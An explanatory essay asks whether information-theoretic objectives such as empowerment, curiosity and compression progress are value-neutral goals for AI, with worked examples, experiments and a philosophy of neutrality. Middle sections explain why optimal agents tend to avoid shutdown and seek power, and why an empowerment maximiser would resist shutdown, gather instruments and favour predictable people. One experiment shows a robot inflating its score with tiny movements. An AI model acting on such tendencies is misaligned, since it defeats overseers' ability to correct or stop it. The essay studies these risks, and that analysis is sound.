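# Are Empowerment, Curiosity, Compression Progress and Effective Complexity Value-Neutral Goals for AI?

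## What the proposals promise and what "value-neutral" can mean

In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to maximise a reward over time. The reward is a number that measures how well the system is doing, and a person usually defines it for a specific task, such as points scored in a game or metres walked by a robot. Empowerment, curiosity, compression progress and effective complexity are candidates for a more general goal. Their definitions come from information theory and the theory of computation, and don't refer to pleasure, health, justice or anything else that people value.

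Writing a reward by hand works well for a narrow task, but it is much harder when the goal is something people care about in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Complexity of value* (last revised in 2016) describes an imagined person trying to explain "worthwhile happiness" to a machine. The machine first proposes a universe full of tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some correction it proposes a human brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and after more correction, a human in a simulated world with hallucinated friends. Each correction adds a fact that did not follow from the earlier ones. Even if someone finished the list of such facts, other people would disagree about what belongs on it.

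A short formula that names no human value seems to avoid both problems, since nobody has to complete a list of values or choose between them. These advantages are separate, because a goal can be easy to write down and still favor some values over others. Such formulas also have a scientific motive. Anatoly Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, points out that nature gives organisms no reward function, so evolution must have given them preferences of their own. A reward that works in any environment and is computed only from what the agent observes during its life might do something similar for machines.

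### The four families

Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. It measures how much an agent's actions can affect the later states of its world, so an agent in an open field has more empowerment than one in a locked cupboard. A designer can also reward an assistant for someone else's empowerment.

Curiosity objectives reward an agent for encountering things it cannot yet predict or, in other versions, for getting better at predicting them. Belikov credits Jürgen Schmidhuber with the first formal methods of this kind. Researchers call such rewards intrinsic motivation because they depend on the agent's own experience or situation rather than an external task score.

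Compression progress, also Schmidhuber's idea, is the number of bits an observer saves on its past data when its compressor improves. This saving is the observer's reward. For example, someone who notices that a long list of numbers is just the squares in order can throw away the list and keep the rule.

The complexity family starts from measures of how organised an object is. Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity is the length of a short description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever the describer treats as random. Charles Bennett's logical depth is the time a near-shortest program takes to produce the object. An AI with such a goal would try to create more objects that score highly on these measures.

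### Bits, channels and programs

Empowerment and many of the curiosity rewards use the theory of information that the engineer Claude Shannon published in 1948. Its basic quantity is entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, ten equally likely outcomes have about 3.32 bits, and a certainty has none. Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable tells you about another. It equals the uncertainty about Y minus the uncertainty that remains once X is known:

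I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between input and output that any choice of inputs can achieve:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

If someone sets a switch up or down with equal probability and a lamp always follows it, the lamp's state has an entropy of 1 bit. Seeing the switch removes all of that uncertainty, so the mutual information is 1 bit. If the lamp instead ends up in the wrong state 10% of the time, whichever way the switch is set, seeing the switch leaves −(0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9), or about 0.47 bits, of uncertainty, and the mutual information drops to about 0.53 bits. Setting the switch with any other probabilities would give less mutual information, so the capacity is also about 0.53 bits.

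It may seem odd that a 10% failure rate costs nearly half of the bit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explains why with a line that carries 1,000 binary digits a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. Subtracting the errors would suggest 990 bits a second. The right figure is 919, because the receiver does not know which digits are the wrong ones. When half the digits are wrong the receiver might as well toss a coin, and the line carries nothing. (A switch that is wrong every single time carries a full bit again, since anyone can learn to read it backwards.)

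Capacity depends on the switch and the lamp, not on how anyone uses them. The mutual information for the reliable switch is 0.47 bits if the switch is up nine days in ten and zero if nobody ever touches it, but the capacity is 1 bit in both cases. An objective based on capacity therefore counts options that nobody takes.

Shannon deliberately left meaning out of his measure of information. He wrote that messages often refer to things in the world, but that these "semantic aspects of communication are irrelevant to the engineering problem", which is to build a system that works for any message someone might select. Warren Weaver, in *Brief Excerpts from Warren Weaver’s Introduction*, says that a message loaded with meaning and a piece of pure nonsense can be exactly equal in information. Ignoring meaning suits telephone engineering, but it is a drawback in a goal, because the switch on a reading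 lamp and the switch on a hospital ventilator each carry one bit and so count equally.

Entropy is also a property of a source of messages, whereas compression and complexity require a measure of single objects. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* illustrates the difference with a source that can send only two messages. Its entropy is at most 1 bit, however complex each message is. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. *Organized Complexity* (2016) notes that random strings score highest. An AI that simply maximised Kolmogorov complexity would therefore produce noise, which is why effective complexity leaves out the random part.

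The definition has a gap in it, since the shortest program in Lisp need not be as long as the shortest program in Python. The invariance theorem limits the damage. For a universal machine U, one that can imitate any other, and any machine T, there is a constant b such that

K_U(x) ≤ K_T(x) + b for every string x

The proof in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) relies on the fact that U can run any program written for T once it has a description of T. The length of that description is a constant that does not depend on x. This constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it may be large. Someone has to choose the language, and that choice can determine which of two objects counts as more complex. If a change of language can shift each object's complexity by up to b bits, it can reverse the order of two objects whose complexities differ by less than 2b.

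### Three senses of neutrality

An objective is neutral in content if it names no human value. All four families pass this test, but so does "make as many paperclips as possible", the stock example of a disastrous AI goal. An objective is neutral in effect if pursuing it favours no way of living over others. It is neutral in justification if its supporters can defend it without appealing to a contested value.

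Political philosophers have debated a similar question about the state for decades. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) describes one version of state neutrality that forbids the state to justify its acts by ideas of the good life on which reasonable people disagree. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality*, thinks this version permits too much. Suppose that legislators make the majority's religion official because they expect this to give the state more authority, and take no view on whether the religion is true. This version would permit the policy because their reason is neutral, even though the policy plainly is not.

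Neutrality of effects has the opposite problem. Patten observes that almost no policy achieves it, including the ones liberals are proudest of. Legal protection of basic liberties, for example, disadvantages dull and unpopular ways of life, which do better where people cannot leave. Defenders of state neutrality usually set this version aside. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* mention one dissenter, Wall, who argued in 2001 that they do so too quickly. Wall's position looks stronger for AI objectives, because a system that maximises one quantity keeps pushing in the same direction for as long as it runs, whereas a law changes the conditions under which people choose and then mostly leaves them alone.

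Patten himself proposes neutrality of treatment, which requires a state to accommodate rival ways of life equally. A public field that any team may book is neutral between softball and cricket, even if the town has too few cricketers for a game. Taxing the goods that one way of life needs at 15% and those its rival needs at 25% is not neutral, whatever the motive and even if nobody changes their habits. An AI that counted everybody's options by the same rule might pass this test and still help some people far more than others.

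Philosophers dispute whether options can be counted neutrally. Michael Garnett (2015), in *Value Neutrality and the Ranking of Opportunity Sets*, asks whether anyone can rank sets of options without taking sides. A choice between a blue car and a train seems to offer more freedom than a choice between a blue car and a red one, though each set has two members. But judgements of variety depend on human interests. People group careers by activity, such as poetry or baseball, rather than by first letter, which would put poets with pitchers. Robert Sugden, whom Garnett discusses, objects that even counting options requires deciding what makes two options different, and that there is no neutral standpoint for deciding this. Ian Carter, who proposes to measure the physical changes a person can bring about, replies that Sugden conflates two questions, because a measure can be neutral between ethical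 outlooks even though the reasons for adopting it are not free of value. Garnett largely sides with Carter, but his own ranking gives weight to variety and to the worth of particular freedoms as well as to number. The same dispute applies to empowerment, since its value in bits depends on which outcomes count as different.

Carter's reply distinguishes how a measure works from why anyone should adopt it, as do other writers. *State Neutrality and Controversial Values in On Liberty* sets out Charles Larmore's reading of John Stuart Mill, on which Mill's principles are neutral between ways of life even though his defence of them relies on the value of individuality, which many people reject. Patten sees no problem with this. A country can stay neutral in a quarrel between two others in order to please a third, and his own case for neutrality openly relies on the value of a fair opportunity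 for self-determination. Someone could defend empowerment in the same way, on the ground that people should be free to shape their own lives, and that defence would be reasonable but not neutral in justification.

A useful objective also cannot be indifferent between outcomes. One that gave every outcome the same score would offer no guidance, and any other ranks some outcomes above the rest. Belikov describes how an agent that seeks empowerment can end up flipping a switch with many settings, and how one that seeks prediction errors can get stuck watching a source of noise. The formulas give these outcomes high scores even though nobody chose them as values. It is therefore more useful to ask which outcomes an objective favours, how strongly, and whether people with different values could accept that. For example, a monk and a merchant could both accept an assistant that mildly prefers to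 keep options open, but the monk could not accept one whose preference was strong enough to stop him from taking vows.

### The complexity-of-value thesis

The main objection to all such goals is that no short formula captures what people value. Yudkowsky means this in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, so a goal that led an AI to act well without observing humans any further would have to contain a great deal of information. This claim goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, on which an AI of any intelligence could have almost any goal. Even if that thesis is true, a good goal could still be easy to write down.

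Yudkowsky starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including life, happiness, knowledge, beauty, friendship, just distribution, power, freedom, peace, and adventure and novelty. Attempts to reduce one item to another tend to fail once the optimiser is strong. A weak happiness maximiser might give people a little more freedom because freedom makes them happier, but a powerful one has more effective means, such as creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Each of the proposals resembles something on Frankena's list (empowerment is close to freedom and power, curiosity to knowledge and novelty), which on this view is the problem with them. Yudkowsky cites Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to better compression of the senses as a cautionary example.

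Three claims support the thesis: value consists of many independent facts, no simple principle generates them, and a specification with a small part missing may lose nearly everything. For example, an AI might grasp all of a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to live it. Yudkowsky supports the second claim with a counting argument. There are far fewer short programs than long strings, so far fewer than 1 in 1,024 strings of 1,000 bytes can be compressed to 990 bytes. This gives the claim only limited support, because the argument applies to strings picked at random, and human values came from evolution and culture, which may well have left patterns in them. Yudkowsky concedes that there is no general proof that every simple proposal must fail.

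He says a simple goal would refute the thesis if developers could feasibly and acceptably run it, and could reliably know beforehand that it would achieve enough of what is valuable. A goal that succeeded by luck would not count. Neither would a tiny program that found human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories, because it would need too much computing power and would create and discard thinking beings.

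The thesis also exempts what Yudkowsky calls "meta" solutions, in which the AI learns its goal from people, so it isn't an objection to a system trained on large amounts of human judgement. One commenter on *Complexity of value*, the version of the essay on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, doubts that the degree of complexity matters much in practice. The commenter argues that even if all humans were certain they wanted only diamonds, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one exact specification. The only exception the commenter sees is the view that we should maximise complexity itself.

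An assistant that raises a person's empowerment falls between the two kinds of solution. Its formula is short and fixed, and the assistant never learns what the person wants. But it leaves the choices to the person, who already has the information that the formula lacks. If such assistants reliably left people better off by their own standards, a defender of the thesis would have to count the person as part of the specification.

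## Empowerment as an agent's own goal

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment as a single quantity to guide any animal or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. *Empowerment* starts with guides that each suit only one kind of creature: sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee, money for a person. All three are valuable partly because they open up further options. Othello players similarly learned to treat mobility, the number of moves available to them, as an advantage in itself.

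Counting actions would be too crude, since a hundred different actions may all have the same result and one action may have a different result every time. The three researchers therefore treat the agent's world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it through its own sensors some steps later. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

E = max over p(aⁿ) of I(Aⁿ; S_{t+n})

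Here Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions starting at time t, and S_{t+n} is the sensor reading after the last of them. The horizon, n, is the number of steps ahead over which empowerment is measured. An agent whose hundred actions all lead to the same reading has zero bits of empowerment, and one that can reliably bring about either of two readings has 1 bit. To base decisions on empowerment, an agent has to compute it separately for each situation it might enter, which *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* calls the context-dependent version.

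### Counting reachable states

To calculate empowerment, one lists every sequence of n actions, predicts how likely each end state is after each sequence, and finds the probability distribution over sequences that maximizes the mutual information between sequence and end state. The last step usually uses the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which starts with all sequences equally likely and works out how often each end state would then occur. It raises the probability of sequences whose distribution of end states differs more from this average, lowers the probability of the others, and repeats until the probabilities converge.

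In a deterministic world, no uncertainty about the end state remains once the sequence of actions is known. The agent does best by making every reachable state equally likely, so its empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states it can reach.

In a simple example, an agent on a 5 by 5 grid can move one cell up, down, left or right, or stay where it is, and its sensors report its position. It can reach five cells in one step from the centre, so its one-step empowerment there is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. From a corner it can reach only three, which gives log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

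| Steps ahead | From the centre | From a corner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 cells, 2.32 bits | 3 cells, 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 13 cells, 3.70 bits | 6 cells, 2.58 bits |
| 3 | 21 cells, 4.39 bits | 10 cells, 3.32 bits |
| 4 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 15 cells, 3.91 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

An agent that follows this measure leaves the corner and heads for the middle. If its horizon is eight steps, it has no reason to move, because it can get from any cell to any other within eight steps.

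Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, work through an unbounded grid, where an agent looking five steps ahead can reach 61 cells and so has 5.93 bits everywhere. A fixed box on the grid blocks some paths and lowers the value of nearby cells to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent can push has the opposite effect. The agent can now bring about many combinations of its own position and the box's, about 221 of them from the best cell, and its empowerment there is 7.79 bits. Nobody told the formula that boxes matter. (The effect does require a sensor for the box. Without one the whole grid goes back to 5.93 bits.)

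### Potential and effective empowerment

The capacity measures the most control an agent could have from a state under any behaviour, which researchers now often call potential empowerment. Effective empowerment is the mutual information under the agent's actual behaviour. From the centre of the small grid, there are 25 two-step sequences but only 13 end cells. Five of the sequences lead back to the start, and only one leads two cells up. An agent that picks among the 25 at random therefore has an effective empowerment of 3.54 bits. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm adjusts the probabilities of the sequences to make all 13 end cells equally likely, which gives 3.70 bits. An agent that always stays put has the same 3.70 bits of potential empowerment but zero effective empowerment.

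The formula therefore uses the maximising behaviour only to score a state. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) states that, when the agent is a human, the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that achieves the capacity is not a prediction of what the person will do. The distinction also matters for design, because rewarding potential empowerment sends an agent to places where it could do many different things, whereas rewarding effective empowerment gets it to do them.

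### Estimates for larger worlds

Listing action sequences soon becomes impractical, since five actions give 3,125 sequences of five steps and almost ten million of ten. Adding up single-step values takes less computation but can give the wrong answer. Belikov describes a world in which an agent makes two binary choices and then sees whether they differed. The first choice has no visible effect, and nobody can predict the effect of the second without knowing the first, so the single-step values add up to zero. The two-step empowerment, however, is 1 bit.

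A sequence fixed in advance also describes most behaviour poorly, since animals and robots react to what happens on the way. Closed-loop versions of empowerment let each action depend on what the agent has observed so far. Many of them replace the action sequence with a choice among skills, where a skill is a policy such as "walk north" or "pick up the block". Empowerment is then how much knowing the chosen skill helps to predict the later state.

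Worlds with continuous positions cause a different difficulty, because an agent that could set its position with unlimited precision and read it back perfectly could send itself an unlimited number of bits. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) adds noise to the sensor and then treats the link from actions to sensors as a linear channel with a limit on total action strength. A standard method called water-filling allocates that strength where actions have the most effect. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) adds noise to the actions instead. Without this noise, two skills whose paths never share a point would count as completely distinct even if the paths were very close together.

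Their method estimates potential empowerment from recordings of past behaviour, with no new trials. Most other methods need the agent to practise. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, for example, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a set of skills together with a classifier that predicts which skill was running from a starting state and a later one. If the predictions are good, the skills lead to distinguishable states, and the quality of the predictions gives a lower bound on empowerment. A second policy receives that estimate as its reward, so it learns to reach states where the estimate is high. In each practice run, the second policy acts first, and then a randomly chosen skill takes over from the state it reaches.

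The formula counts every outcome that some sequence of actions could produce, including ones the agent would never find, while the estimate counts only what the agent has learned to do. The estimate is more useful for predicting behaviour, but two agents in the same spot can have different scores because one has practised more.

### What self-empowering agents do

The best-known demonstration uses a pendulum. *Information Driven Self-Organization of Complex Robotic Behaviors* cites work in which empowerment worked as an objective for balancing a pole, with no reward for balance. The upright position is unstable, so small differences in how the agent pushes soon lead to very different positions. When the pole hangs straight down, it is much harder for a weak motor to move it to different positions.

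In mazes, empowerment tends to be high at junctions and in central corridors. Klyubin and colleagues computed it for a maze of 100 cells, looking ten steps ahead, and found values from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, or about 23 to 85 reachable cells. Cells with high empowerment were mostly those with a short average distance to the other cells. Dead ends have low empowerment, and a dead agent has none, because Klyubin and colleagues treat all its actions as having the same effect.

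Until recently, nearly all such results came from small worlds like these. Ji and colleagues tested their method in three larger settings. In the first, a simulated four-legged robot walks in a closed arena. When the researchers counted every variable of the scene, including joint angles and the robot's position, the robot learned to go to the middle of the arena and stay there. When they counted only the position of a ball, it learned to walk to the ball and then used its skills to kick it in different directions. A robot gripper with three cubes learned to stay close to the cubes. Two earlier learning methods did worse. With one, the robot stayed largely still in the arena, and with the other, it sometimes kicked the ball into the corner, where it could do the least with it.

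The third setting was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights off enemies. After a billion training steps, the agent unlocked 7 to 8 of the game's 22 achievements per run, without any reward for achievements. The best earlier result for this general kind of reward was about 5.5. The agent collected wood and saplings, built a crafting table, and killed or dodged zombies. Early in training it also built a "house" of plants and tables as a defence. An agent rewarded only for each step it stayed alive learned to survive but not to make things.

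These results are good evidence that the objective can produce rich behaviour at scale, with two reservations. First, the researchers measured empowerment only over the agent's inventory, and this choice probably helped because many of the game's achievements consist of getting or making items. Second, a high score did not always mean interesting behaviour. With one version of the classifier and many continuous variables, the robot raised the estimate by learning tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart.

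*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, September 2026) shows how empowerment differs from another way of valuing options. It tests agents on a 5 by 5 grid with food in two opposite corners. Each step uses one unit of energy, a meal adds fifteen, and an agent dies when it runs out. Food comes and goes, and an agent can tell whether a corner has any only by standing in it. The empowerment agent, with a horizon of five steps, went to one food source and stayed near it. Energy was part of the state and a starved agent can do nothing, so it was worth staying near food even though corners give the least empowerment on an empty grid.

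The rival agent follows the maximum occupancy principle, which rewards variety in the actions and states the agent actually goes through. It kept travelling between the two corners while its energy was high and went straight to food when its energy ran low. It made the trip 13.3 times per thousand steps, compared with 3.8 for an agent based on active inference (a theory on which agents act to reach expected states and reduce uncertainty), matched for randomness and lifespan. The researchers describe the empowerment agent as similar to the active-inference one. The comparison is a little unfair to empowerment, because the other corner is eight steps away, beyond the agent's five-step horizon, and the researchers considered that ten steps required too much computation. Still, the two goals differ in kind, because an empowerment agent, unlike an occupancy agent, is rewarded for options it never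 uses.

### Control, reliability and survival

All these agents favour control, and the formula also rewards reliable effects. Belikov splits empowerment into the variety of outcomes minus their unpredictability. Suppose one room has four levers, each of which always opens its own door, and another has sixteen levers, each of which opens its own door half the time and otherwise opens one of the sixteen at random. The first room gives 2 bits of empowerment and the second about 1.17, so an empowerment maximiser chooses the first, though a gambler might well prefer the second, as might anyone who needs what is behind the twelfth door.

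An agent that maximizes empowerment avoids death without a separate survival term in the formula, because a dead agent has zero bits of empowerment, which is the minimum. The occupancy agent avoids death for a similar reason, and this preference seems to come with any objective that rewards future possibilities.

None of these preferences depends on what the control is for. Klyubin and colleagues make this point with an example from evolution. If animals live in complete darkness, selection for empowerment will remove their eyes, assuming that eyes use resources. But if an animal can produce a flash that it can see, selection will keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash is useful.

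Empowerment is not neutral in effect when it is an agent's own goal, because it ranks a secure and well-equipped life in a predictable place above a risky or committed one. Many people would agree with that ranking much of the time, but soldiers, monks and mountaineers often would not.

### Why most goals reward keeping options open

There is a mathematical reason why so many people would agree. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, asked what the best behaviour looks like when nobody knows which reward an agent is pursuing. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a world with a list of states, a list of actions and fixed probabilities for where each action leads. They define the power of a state s as the average, over many possible reward functions R, of how well an optimal agent could do from there:

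POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E_R[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward of an optimal agent that starts in s, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives each step relative to the one before. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state because the agent can't control where it starts. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one other, the state has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the larger of two such numbers.

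The main theorems are about "most" reward functions, counted over the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states. For example, suppose an agent at a fork can go left to shutdown or go right and settle in either of two rooms. Any three different rewards, say 0, 1 and 5, can be assigned to the three final states in six ways. Shutdown gets the 5 in only two of them, so going right is optimal in the other four. With a thousand rooms on the right, shutdown would be best in only 1 of every 1,001 cases.

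Turner and colleagues prove two general versions of this. If the possibilities after one action include a copy of the possibilities after another, then for at least half of such reassignments (leaving out ties) the first action is at least as good a choice, however much the agent cares about the future. An agent that cares only about its long-run average reward also tends to end up in the larger set of places where it could settle. Such agents therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In the game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal not to walk into a ghost, even though most of those functions are unrelated to the game's score.

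The theorems make strong assumptions about the world, which must have finitely many states and the right symmetries, and about the agent, which must see which state it is in and act optimally. "Most" gives every reassignment of rewards equal weight, although developers do not choose rewards by shuffling them. Turner and colleagues accept this and reply that rewards without bad incentives may still be hard to write. They also state that the theorems do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. The definition of power does not make seeking it optimal. In one of their small worlds, the path to the state with more power (3/4 versus 2/3) is optimal with a probability of only 1/3, because it is a detour for most rewards.

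Power in this sense is close to empowerment but not the same. Turner and colleagues describe two states that have equal empowerment at every horizon, although the agent can choose its intermediate and final stops independently in only one of them. They note that measuring empowerment over whole paths might fix this. They also use a lottery to illustrate a weakness that their own measure shares with potential empowerment. Some choice of ticket would win, so in principle a buyer has the power to win, but nobody would say the buyer has that power.

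Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue for a tighter link. AIXI, devised by Marcus Hutter, is an idealised agent that considers every computable environment and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer could run it. Self-AIXI is a variant that learns to predict its own behaviour and does not plan through every possible future. Hayashi and Takahashi work with a form of it that includes a penalty for the difference D between its current behaviour ζ and the optimal policy π*. They then derive, for a common approximation to empowerment,

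approximate empowerment = empowerment − (sum over steps of D(π* ‖ ζ))

As the agent learns, D shrinks to zero and the left-hand side rises. They conclude that an ideal agent maximises empowerment and that power-seeking can be a drive in its own right as well as a way to get reward.

That conclusion goes further than the derivation. When D reaches zero, the approximation is exact for the states the agent visits, but nothing in the equation leads the agent to states where empowerment is high. Suppose the largest reward lies at the end of a one-way tunnel. A reward maximiser that knows this will go in, while an empowerment maximiser will stay out. The paper, which reports no experiments, is more convincing about ties. If two regions offer the same reward but one gives more control, a reward maximiser may be indifferent between them, while an empowerment maximiser will prefer the one that gives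 more control.

### When the means becomes the goal

Turner and colleagues write about agents that gather options while pursuing goals other than empowerment. Their results describe a tendency across many goals, which leaves room for exceptions, and a careful developer could look for one, such as a reward that makes accepting shutdown the best choice. Such exceptions are much harder to find when empowerment is itself the goal. Shutdown has the lowest possible score, so an agent that maximizes its total empowerment over a long future will avoid shutdown whenever it can foresee it and has an alternative that leaves it any control.

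An agent with a goal beyond empowerment also has a reason to stop gathering options. Someone who saves for a house eventually buys it and has less money. An empowerment maximiser would buy the house only if it opened up more options than the money did. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, one policy builds up empowerment by collecting tools or walking to a ball, and the estimated empowerment falls when a separate skill uses it up. This happens only because the researchers hand control to a random skill, without which the first policy would keep standing next to the ball.

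The logarithm softens this somewhat. Doubling the number of reachable states adds just 1 bit, so an agent with a million options gains as much from a second million as an agent with two options gains from two more. If each further option takes about the same effort to get, the gain per option falls quickly. But it doesn't reach zero until the agent can bring about every state its sensors can distinguish, and the agent could also get better sensors. *Empowerment* lists moving to a better place and changing one's own sensors and actuators as the two ways to raise the score. The second is adaptation in an evolving animal, but in an AI system it would mean acquiring more instruments and more means of acting, with no particular use in mind.

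Other agents matter to an empowerment maximiser mainly because they affect the channel between its actions and the results. Belikov points out that unpredictable neighbours lower an agent's empowerment by adding noise to this channel, while regular or submissive ones leave it high. Two agents can even earn the full reward by sending each other arbitrary messages and giving predictable replies. So the objective gives an agent no reason to harm others as such, but it does give it a reason to prefer predictable neighbours to people who value their independence, and to compete with others for anything that widens its own control.

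The original proposal was more modest than this. Klyubin and colleagues sum it up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", and recommend seeking power, money and control as a rule of thumb for someone who does not know what to do. *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) presents empowerment mainly as a guide to how the senses and movements of organisms might evolve. Empowerment is hard to fault as a tie-breaker, and Turner's theorems help to explain why. Garg and colleagues use it in a similar way, as a bonus that guides where a goal-seeking agent explores first. But such a bonus supplements a main goal, which someone still has to choose.

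## What the designer must choose before empowerment can be computed

Before anyone can calculate an empowerment bonus, a designer must also decide which outcomes count as different, how many steps ahead to look, and whether some differences matter more than others. (The standard formula counts them all equally.) In the survey *Empowerment — an Introduction* (2013), Christoph Salge, Cornelius Glackin and Daniel Polani write that the formalism should have the same structure in most situations, "apart from minor niche-dependent parameters". The structure does stay the same, but the parameters are not minor, because each can change which of two situations scores higher.

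### Which differences count

Suppose an assistant can leave a person in either a lamp room or a flat. The lamp room has no exit, but the person can set its lamp to any of eight colours. In the flat, which has no lamp, the person can walk to any of four positions. The empowerment scores of the two places depend on the state description, which is the list of features used to tell outcomes apart.

| What the designer records | Lamp room | Flat |
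|---|---|---|
| Location only | 1 outcome, 0 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| Location and lamp colour | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 4 outcomes, 2 bits |
| Location, lamp colour and the flat's four doors | 8 outcomes, 3 bits | 64 outcomes, 6 bits |

The last row assumes the person has time to open or shut every door, which gives 16 arrangements for each of the four places. Neither place changes, but adding colour to the description makes the lamp room the better place, and adding the doors makes it the worse one again.

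Renaming the colours would not change the score, because mutual information depends on which outcomes are distinct, not on their names. Splitting an outcome in two can raise the score but never lower it, and merging two outcomes does the reverse. Splitting raises the score only if the person can control the new difference, so recording the weather outside the flat would add nothing. Klyubin and colleagues likewise found that when an agent cannot move a box, being able to see it does not change the empowerment of any cell on the grid. The score therefore reflects only differences that the agent can control, including those that nobody cares about.

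Designers can use this choice to steer an agent. The 2013 survey suggests giving an agent a location sensor if it should concentrate on changing its location. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* includes the choice in its equations, as a matrix that selects which parts of the future state the agent tries to control. Ji and colleagues' walking robot stood in the middle of its arena until they counted only the position of a ball, a choice that took the place of a reward for playing with the ball.

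Recording everything to avoid choosing can make empowerment the same in every situation. Suppose the record includes the agent's own past actions. With five actions available at each of five steps, there are 3,125 possible histories, all distinct, so the agent has 11.6 bits of empowerment everywhere, even in a locked cupboard where its actions have no other effect. The score then gives the agent no reason to go anywhere. Salge and his co-authors call this problem the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", after gods so knowing and powerful that they must take on limited forms to interact meaningfully with the world.

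Another way is to let the agent's body determine which differences count. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, want a measure that works for any set of senses and limbs without external tuning, and that reflects what the particular body can do. They put empowerment-seeking agents with different bodies into a simulated world of blocks, and the agents produced discernibly different worlds. This approach suits animals, whose senses are already fixed by evolution, better than machines, whose sensors an engineer picks. An assistant could perhaps count only the differences that the person it helps can perceive, but that would include trivial ones, such as the lamp's eight colours, and miss important ones, such as the presence of carbon monoxide, which people cannot smell.

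For continuous quantities, the designer makes the same choice by assuming a noise level. On a slider one metre long, a sensor that resolves position to the nearest ten centimetres can distinguish about ten positions, or 3.3 bits, while one that resolves it to the nearest centimetre can distinguish about a hundred, or 6.6 bits. A designer who assumes less noise in one variable than in another therefore counts finer differences in the first.

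### How far ahead to look

Suppose a person can have either a shopping voucher or a place on a training course. The voucher opens 16 outcomes at once and no more later, so it is worth 4 bits at any horizon. The course opens only 2 outcomes at first (1 bit) but 64 after ten steps (6 bits). An assistant that looks one step ahead will give the person the voucher, while one that looks ten steps ahead will enrol them on the course.

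A designer who averages over several horizons still has to choose the weights. If the ten-step score has weight w and the one-step score has weight 1 − w, the course scores 1 + 5w bits, which exceeds the voucher's 4 bits only when w is above 0.6. Many recent methods set these weights with the discount factor γ. They score a randomly chosen later moment, and nearer moments are more likely to be chosen. On average the moment is about ten steps away when γ is 0.9 and about a hundred when it is 0.99.

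Very short and very long horizons are easy to rule out. With a horizon of one step, an agent in a small room whose walls are a step away has as much empowerment as an agent in an open field. With a very long horizon, every position has the same empowerment, as on the 5 by 5 grid at eight steps. The right horizon lies somewhere in the wide range between these extremes and depends on the size of the world and the kind of plans people have. Anything even just beyond the horizon adds nothing to empowerment, so a movable box doesn't raise the empowerment of an agent too far away to reach it in time.

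For people, the choice of horizon can favour one way of living over another. A one-month horizon will usually favour cash, while a thirty-year horizon will usually favour education. If the score depended on what the person could perceive at the end of the horizon, a dying patient would have zero empowerment at thirty years whatever anyone did. An assistant maximising that score would therefore have no reason to help the patient get home for a last summer.

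### A theorem linking empowerment to reward

These choices would matter less if more empowerment reliably gave people more of what they wanted. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, present what they believe is the first formal link of this kind. Their assistants, which they tested in simulated games, raise a person's effective empowerment, here a discounted sum over time:

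𝓔 = expected sum over t of γᵗ · I(A_t; S₊ | history up to t)

A_t is the person's action at step t, and S₊ is the state at a random later moment. The assistant does not know the person's reward function. Let J be the value that the person achieves on average over all the reward functions they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem is that, for γ close enough to 1,

√𝓔 ≤ (β/e) · J, or equivalently J ≥ (e/β) · √𝓔

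Here e is about 2.72, 𝓔 is in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits), and β measures how consistently the person chooses better actions over worse ones. If β is 4, an effective empowerment of 0.25 nats guarantees an average value of at least 0.34, and 1 nat guarantees at least 0.68.

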